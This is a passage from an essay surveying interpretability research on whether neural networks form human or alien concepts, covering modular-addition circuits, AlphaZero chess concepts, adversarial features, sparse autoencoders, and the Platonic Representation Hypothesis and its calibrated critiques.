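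The averaging method has a weakness that the rotating method lacks. Opposite numbers, such as 3 and 9 or 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. If the network uses averaging, it should be less confident about numbers that are far apart on the circle, and it was. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle at a time, the formula for averaging explained about 99 percent of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75 percent for rotation. The network got 33 percent of sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three. A researcher who found the circles and stopped there would have credited the network with the wrong algorithm.

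*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a more abstract one, in which each circle narrows down the answer and all the circles together determine it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports waves and trigonometric formulas even in a network that receives its numbers as images.

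So researchers have found an unexpected mechanism that passes demanding tests, but it is limited evidence about what SAEs and probes can find. They found it mostly by inspecting a tiny network by hand, and although the network's way of adding surprised them, they already knew the mathematics. The network used known concepts in an unexpected place, much as the Othello network did with "mine" and "yours" and Claude did with the line-break curve.

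### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

Chess offers a harder test, because people have been refining its concepts for centuries. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up any human concepts by imitating people, as a language model could.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts first. They trained linear probes for 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops, and for the components of the formula that an older program, Stockfish 8, uses to evaluate a position. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. Their scores began to rise quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and in the trained network they usually peaked about halfway through the layers. Probes for random labels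 scored zero everywhere. So AlphaZero had made many human concepts easier for probes to detect, although McGrath and colleagues note that such probes show correlation, not causation.

The exceptions are more relevant to the question of projection. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats increasingly well at first, then less well. Probes for Stockfish's overall score also made some large errors that followed a pattern. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board as it stands, while AlphaZero's activations seem to reflect the coming capture. So although the researchers chose the concept, the probe's errors pointed to something that the concept did not include.

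Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline inside a single network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, and deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. They describe this as a drift toward "alien representations". The accuracy figures alone don't establish that, because the deeper layers may have discarded information that was no longer needed, or kept it in a form the test could not detect, as happened when researchers probed the Othello network for black and white.

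To find unfamiliar concepts, researchers have to start from something other than a list of familiar ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own preferences. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. They compared its activations z⁺ along the preferred continuation with its activations z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a direction v with

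v·z⁺ > v·z⁻ at every step

Using no human labels at this stage, the researchers chose the direction v whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most of them at zero. If such a direction represents a concept, the concept is stronger throughout the plan that AlphaZero prefers. They reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece.

Most directions that satisfy the condition could still be accidental, so Schut and colleagues added two filters. The first tested whether a weaker AI player improved faster at positions of that kind after training on examples of the concept. The second tested for novelty, keeping only directions with information that appeared in the activations for AlphaZero's own games but not in those for human games.

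In one of the resulting positions, most players would continue an attack near Black's king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the edge of the board and starts moving its pieces to the other side. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres across the whole board, but say any such label oversimplifies it.

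Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts from examples, without names. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and solved a new set. The earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the share of answers that matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
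| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the experiment was very small. The scores in the first three rows look like twelfths and those in the last row like sixteenths, which suggests that each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round. If so, the fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. Even if the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The players may also have improved through practice or by learning AlphaZero's general style. To separate these effects from learning the concepts, the experiment would also need to include puzzles built around a concept nobody had taught the players.

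Even so, this is the best example so far of researchers extracting an unnamed category from a network and teaching it to people. The category was probably close to what the players already knew. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. Their method also couldn't have found a concept too strange to teach, because the first filter would have removed it.

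### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide stronger evidence that networks use categories people lack. Researchers can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody notices, and a classifier will label it a cat. Many researchers regarded these *adversarial examples* as a defect unrelated to real images. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the change may add a pattern that really is associated with photographs of cats, although people can't see it.

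They made this precise for a choice between two classes. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let f(x) measure how strongly some pattern is present in image x. The pattern is useful for classification if

average of y·f(x) > 0

A pattern is *robustly* useful if the average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to every image. These patterns are useful but not robust, because they help on ordinary photographs but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

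The experiment used small photographs of ten kinds of object. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training photograph imperceptibly until a classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. The researchers trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

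| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10 percent. If every dog in the training data is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats and score about zero. The classifier in the last row got 43.7 percent right, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns, which pointed to the correct class.

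The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that researchers can also construct some that contain no such pattern, so a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

Buckner asks whether the patterns are artifacts, like a lens flare, or real regularities that human eyes miss. The experiment can't settle this, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. A pattern that came from how the photographs were gathered or compressed would predict the labels in both sets but fail on photographs from elsewhere. Researchers could test for this by using photographs from other cameras and collections.

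A category can belong to a network whether or not it reflects a real regularity in the world. A classifier can use a camera artifact, just as a model trained on Galen's books can use a phlegmatic feature. The difference matters to scientists who want to learn about the world from a network. Boge (2024) worries that a network has found a sound regularity for which nobody has a concept. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* names this more hopeful case after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners. Researchers often have the opposite worry, that a network has found a cue of that sort. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, matched experimental accuracy in two thirds of the cases in a 2020 competition. But a staff member at Foldit, a protein-folding game, remarked that AlphaFold "hasn't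 directly increased our understanding" of how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

The image experiment shows that networks have categories that people lack, but it doesn't show that SAEs or probes can find them. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the patterns are useful for classifying images by training a second classifier on them, so they didn't have to locate the patterns inside the network or describe them.

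### Discovering which concepts matter

Results with SAEs have been mixed. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) propose that this is because SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts but poor at acting on known ones.

SAEs have clearly done poorly in some comparisons with simpler methods. In one evaluation of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly. In another, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods were better at detection than an SAE. Asking a model to mention something also worked better than strengthening the matching latent. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority. Peng and colleagues explain the failures at detection by noting that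 an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain more information about the text than the activation does.

In the successful cases, researchers did not choose a target concept in advance. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the latents that predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and labelled them. An SAE trained on headlines had latents for protests, economic inequality and cats. One trained on speeches in the US Congress had latents for complaints about inaction, for North Dakota, and for people named Katie or Kathryn, a category that researchers are unlikely to have been looking for.

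But the concepts were "unknown" only in the sense that the researchers didn't know which ones would turn up or which would predict anything. They already knew all the concepts themselves. This was almost guaranteed, because Peng and colleagues define a concept in practice by a description in ordinary language, so a category that nobody can describe would count as a failure to interpret the latent. The method can still be very useful. For example, an auditor might learn that a model for screening job applicants reacts to something no one had thought to check. But the method doesn't answer sceptics who suspect that people only recognise what they already have words for.

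Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a less familiar category. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one latent was active because the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same latent was active in a list of scientific references, where the model was about to write the year of a journal's 36th volume. The first volume had appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995, though the reference doesn't show this addition. The category can be described in plain English, but a person choosing categories for a probe would be very unlikely to group journal volumes with arithmetic exercises.

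In biology, researchers can check some discoveries against evidence outside the network. Elana Simon and James Zou, in *InterPLM* (2024), trained SAEs on ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. One latent responded to the Nudix box, a short stretch that certain enzymes share. It also responded strongly to a protein whose entry in a major database didn't mention a Nudix box, and a second database confirmed that the protein has one. The latent had led to a new member of a known category, as a natural kind should. Simon and Zou also found latents with a consistent pattern that matched no existing annotation. Unlike the Nudix latent, these are candidates for new categories, but a database can't confirm them because nobody has recorded what they would stand for.

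### Categories without names

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that if a network uses categories people have no words for, researchers may have to invent some. They say a good new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. To create one, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. They made one word that controls the length of the model's answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied.

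These words stand for concepts that the researchers already had, since the training examples determine what each word does, as they do for a probe. A later paper by Hewitt and colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), comes closer to finding a new category. They asked models to explain the new words, then tested whether the explanations had the same effect in prompts as the words themselves. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but make the model behave as if it had read the new word. This is evidence that the model groups some words in ways that people don't.

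In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose searching for "xeno-representations", distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They suspect that interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside networks because of their search methods, since even SAEs are usually judged by whether people can name the latents. Language models are also trained on human text, which is another reason for the familiarity. But image classifiers give the suspicion some support, because the unfamiliar patterns appeared there as soon as an experiment didn't require anyone to recognise them.

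Their most ambitious argument is based on the number of possible distinctions. Any property of a network's internal state corresponds to the set of states that have it. Three neurons that can only be on or off have 8 possible states, which form 2⁸, or 256, such sets. In general, N states allow 2ᴺ properties. If activations could take any value on a continuous scale, there would be infinitely many states, and by a theorem of Georg Cantor, even an infinite list could not include every set of them. An infinite list can include every finite description, so some properties would have no finite description.

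Cantor's theorem does imply that some sets of a network's possible states can't be described, if those states form a continuous range, but it doesn't follow that the network uses those sets. The same argument proves that some sets of temperatures on a mercury thermometer can't be described, and this doesn't mean that thermometers have alien concepts. A stored network is also a finite file of numbers, so any distinction it draws can be described by giving the file and specifying which neuron to look at. No stored network could therefore compute a property that has no finite description.

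Pierucci and colleagues accept that real networks are finite and that only experiments can show which distinctions a network uses. For finite networks, they replace the infinite gap with a practical one, since a description may exist but be far too long for anyone to understand. That worry is reasonable, but counting can't establish how often this happens, because training may favour distinctions with short descriptions, as it did in the networks that add on a circle.

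Their more useful proposal is to separate locating a representation from saying what it means. A candidate would have to meet three conditions: researchers can find it again in different contexts, changing it has reliable and specific effects, and attempts to describe it give weak or conflicting answers while the structure itself stays the same. They recommend choosing candidates on one set of data and testing their effects on another. In the meantime, researchers could refer to a latent by a number instead of requiring a label, which led the labelling model to propose a theme of authority for Starkville and Tony Stark.

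The third condition is the troublesome one because a structure can be hard to describe for reasons unrelated to alien concepts. An SAE may have merged two ordinary features into one latent, or researchers may have drawn a curve through points that the network treats separately. Pierucci and colleagues imagine moving an activation gradually from "love" toward Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and ask what lies between them. A halfway point always exists in the geometry, but they acknowledge that it matters only if the network does something distinctive there. All their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

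A category that seems new may be one that people already have, as the networks that multiply show. Before 2026, their structure might well have met all three conditions. The networks used some internal structure to get correct answers, and the usual analysis of it produced only a dense tangle of frequencies. The concept needed to explain it turned out to be the order of the powers of a number, which mathematicians had known for centuries.

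## Do different networks arrive at the same categories, and would that matter?

The biologist Ernst Mayr once lived among people in the mountains of New Guinea who had 136 names for the 137 species of birds he could tell apart there. Neither list came from the other, so the agreement is hard to explain unless the birds fall into roughly those groups. This is evidence that species are more than a European habit of sorting animals.

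Agreement between observers counts only if they are independent, as Wimsatt's methods have to be. Physicians in Baghdad, Salerno and Paris agreed about the four humors, but they had learned about them from the same books. Independent observers need different teachers, and ideally different senses and purposes. Mayr and his hosts all had human eyes, so they might have shared a grouping that only an observer with human eyes would pick out.

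If networks with different designs and training data end up with the same features, those features are unlikely to be quirks of one network. Agreement between SAEs with different seeds can't show this, because they are all trained on the same network.

### Comparing networks by their neighbours

*Zoom In* claims that similar features form in different networks, an idea known as *universality*. Olah and colleagues had found a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several kinds of image network, including some trained on photographs of places rather than objects. They considered this evidence anecdotal. Curves and edges are an efficient way to describe almost any picture, so networks could share features for them without sharing features for dogs or deception. Researchers also recognise a curve detector in a second network more easily than a neuron that responds to cat faces, car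 fronts and cat legs, so they may notice the features that match and overlook those that don't.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that as networks grow more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks are supposed to recover the reality that casts them.

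An image network and a language model have activations of different lengths, and their entries don't correspond, so we can't compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar activations in the image network. Then they found the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, and counted the items on both lists:

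score = (items on both lists) / 10, averaged over all 1,024 items

Huh and colleagues scored pairs of networks by the share of each item's nearest neighbours that both networks have in common. Two networks that arrange everything identically score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image networks. In a separate test of 78 image networks, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. But agreement between language and image networks reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

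They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by telling pairs of things that occur together from random pairs. In theory, the best such network makes the similarity of a and b equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. If thunder and lightning occur together 20 times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 3. When every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so both networks learn the same similarities.

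Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires pictures and text to carry the same information, but in real data they don't. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, although nearly every photograph of one shows it. Conversely, as Huh and colleagues also acknowledge, a belief in freedom of speech is hard to convey in a photograph.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several measures of similarity between networks give positive scores even to random, unrelated activations, and that these scores rise with the ratio of dimensions to test items. Some of the networks in this debate have eight times as many dimensions as there are test items. Depth can also raise the score by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best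 match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 pairs to choose from.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, calculated the score again, and repeated this many times. If s is the real score and τ is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. With a τ of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2. When they reported the best of many layer pairs, they also took the best of many in every shuffle.

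They applied this to 204 pairs of image networks and language models, and asked how closely agreement followed the capability of the language model:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | all the similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | the whole layout, after rotating one to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
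| Shared neighbours | the nearest ten items | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. Some of the wider trend may be real, since the correlation is 0.45 rather than zero. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that networks agree more on relations than on distances, both across the whole layout and among close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence is overlap between neighbours, which is close to the weakest kind.

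Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1 percent of the total, so a picture of a car may have another car among its neighbours because nothing else is closer. When they searched 15 million pictures and captions instead, the agreement score between one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The image network's nearest match might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

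Short captions explain only part of the low score. Longer captions raised agreement, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbours, agreement held steady at every collection size. So image networks and language models seem to share broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but to organise the members of each category differently.

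### From neighbours to features

Two networks can place the same inputs close together yet use different directions for their features. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, networks trained separately on pictures and on text must learn the same representation up to a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance but leaves open which axes are the features, as it did for Eysenck's dimensions of personality. So even fully confirming the Platonic hypothesis wouldn't show which directions a network uses.

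Two sets of activations can share neighbours even when a probe trained on one fails on the other, as an example from astronomy shows. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) compared activations for the same galaxies as seen by two telescopes. In all 31 comparisons, the two sets agreed significantly about which galaxies were alike. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each galaxy's redshift, which measures how far its light has been stretched and indicates its distance. The probes explained about half of the variation in redshift on data from the telescope they were trained on, but on data from the other telescope, every one of them did worse than guessing the average.

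Researchers can compare latents directly across language models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE for four small models from different developers. All four models share the same numbered list of latents, but each has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent can have a different direction in each model. The shared SAE explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate SAEs did. The correlation between a latent's strength in one model and its strength in another was also 1.8 times as high as the correlation between the best-matched latents from separately trained SAEs.

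The training method encourages this result. In about half of the training steps, the models jointly determine which latents are active, and the loss is lower when a code from one model can reconstruct the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that these four models can share a dictionary. Some of the sharing could also come from the text, since all four models process the same passages and SAEs find latents for single words even in random networks. Training a shared SAE on four random networks would show how much of the sharing comes from the text.

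*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several models into a common space and trains a single SAE there. When two models read the same input, they shared about 24 of their 32 most active latents. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, a model the researchers added after training the SAE. They had to fit a translation for OLMo first, but they did not train the SAE any further.

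### When must two minds' concepts translate?

These experiments measure agreement without explaining when to expect it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. They use "latent" in its statistical sense, for a hidden quantity that explains observations, rather than for a unit of an SAE. A latent Λ is *natural* for two parts of the world, x₁ and x₂, if it meets two conditions:

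- *Mediation:* once we know Λ, neither part helps to predict the other, so P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × P(x₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas illustrates both redundancy and mediation. If a sealed container has had time to settle, we can measure the temperature in either of two regions some distance apart and get the same answer, which is redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in the other, which is mediation.

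Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature, while Bob makes exactly the same predictions about both regions using concepts of his own. If Bob's concepts account for everything that connects the two regions, the theorem guarantees that they determine the temperature. The temperature can be worked out from either region alone, so both regions contain this information. That makes it part of what connects them, so Bob's concepts must include it.

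Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of the left-hand region as his "concept", because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more about the right-hand region from the left. Anything Alice can be sure of finding in his concepts must therefore follow from the left-hand region alone. He could equally have chosen the right-hand region, so it must also follow from that region alone.

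The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a biased coin 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeating this. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, unless the coin is close to fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this answer, where 1 bit would mean that knowing the bias didn't help at all.

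Spearman's general intelligence fails the redundancy condition because it can't be worked out from a single test score. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that another explanation of the same scores will include general intelligence, and Thomson's dice model didn't include it.

The theorem's implications for interpretability are weaker than they may seem. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist, and two real networks never make exactly the same predictions. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that Bob's concepts contain enough information to work out the temperature. The calculation might be so complicated that a linear probe would miss it, and Bob might never do it. As in the earlier discussion of deception, information can be present without the network using it. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents because these are compact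 summaries for prediction, but they offer this as an intuition, not as part of the proof.

A natural latent also depends on the observations we start from. In Galen's books, "phlegmatic" connects descriptions of patients with remedies, much as temperature connects two regions of a gas. Two networks trained on those books would therefore probably both have the category.

### The data that networks share

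Today's networks may likewise agree because they learned from the same human sources. Language models learn from much of the same text. Image networks learn largely from photographs of things people thought worth photographing, usually taken at eye level with the object in the middle. The broad categories shared by pictures and text, such as cars and dogs, are also ones people like to photograph and write about. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people designed the satellites and scanners too and chose where to point them.

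Huh and colleagues mention a related bias, which is that AI researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence can't establish what a representation is about, so people who accept the Platonic hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlations for knowledge of reality.

This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to use networks to learn how the world divides into categories. It matters much less to someone who wants to know what is in a network, because a category that a model learned from people is still in the model. The shared data also helps, because researchers are more likely to have a word for a category that came from human writing. They can hope to find familiar categories in language models without believing that every intelligent system would have them. They will have less reason for that hope as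 models learn more from sources other than human writing.

Agreement among networks still can't replace the other tests. If every model learned the same mixture of deception and fiction from novels, a researcher could mislabel it the same way in each one. Pierucci and colleagues add that networks could converge on a distinction that people have no concept for.

### Training on data that people did not select

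To find out whether shared categories come from the world or from people's choices, researchers could train one network on ordinary photographs and another on pictures that nobody chose, taken by cameras on wild animals, drifting buoys and posts at random locations. They could then show both networks the same new scenes and compare which scenes each network places close together and which latents the scenes activate, with untrained networks as a baseline. If "bird" and "tree" appeared in both, photographers' choices couldn't explain it. If the second network divided up the scenes differently, those categories would depend more on people's choices.

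Nobody seems to have run this experiment in full. AlphaZero comes close in one respect, since it learned without any human games and still came to encode many human chess concepts. But people invented chess, so what it learned from was not entirely free of human influence.

Another study that nearly addresses this question compares networks with brains. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of an image network from scratch on 10 million images each. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. They then tested how well a linear map could predict people's brain activity from each network's activations when the people and the network were given the same pictures.

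Training made all three networks more similar to the brain. The one trained on ordinary photographs ended up the most similar, while the others matched mainly the early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as edges. This suggests that simple visual features don't depend on human photographs, and that more complex ones partly do. But the test pictures were ordinary scenes and objects, which gave the network trained on ordinary photographs an advantage. The scores also measure overall similarity, so they can't show whether the network trained on satellite images had a category for, say, animals. And some of the similarity was there before training. In a larger version of the network, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after.

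Galaxies are a better subject in one way, because people had no part in arranging them. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared image networks with a network trained only on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. The image networks that encoded more about a galaxy's mass, distance and star formation also matched the spectrum network more closely in which galaxies they represented as similar. A spectrum looks nothing like a picture, so the match probably reflects something about the galaxies. However, most of the image networks had been trained on everyday photographs, so the comparison doesn't test what a network would learn without them.

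Even here, the way people collected the data affected the results. Telescopes miss faint galaxies, so the distant ones in a catalogue tend to be unusually massive. When Borrell and colleagues trained probes for distance and mass, the two directions consistently overlapped across the networks in the way this bias would predict. The probes were all trained on the same catalogue, so the overlap may come from them rather than from the networks. Comparing more networks would not show which, because their probes would be trained on that catalogue too.
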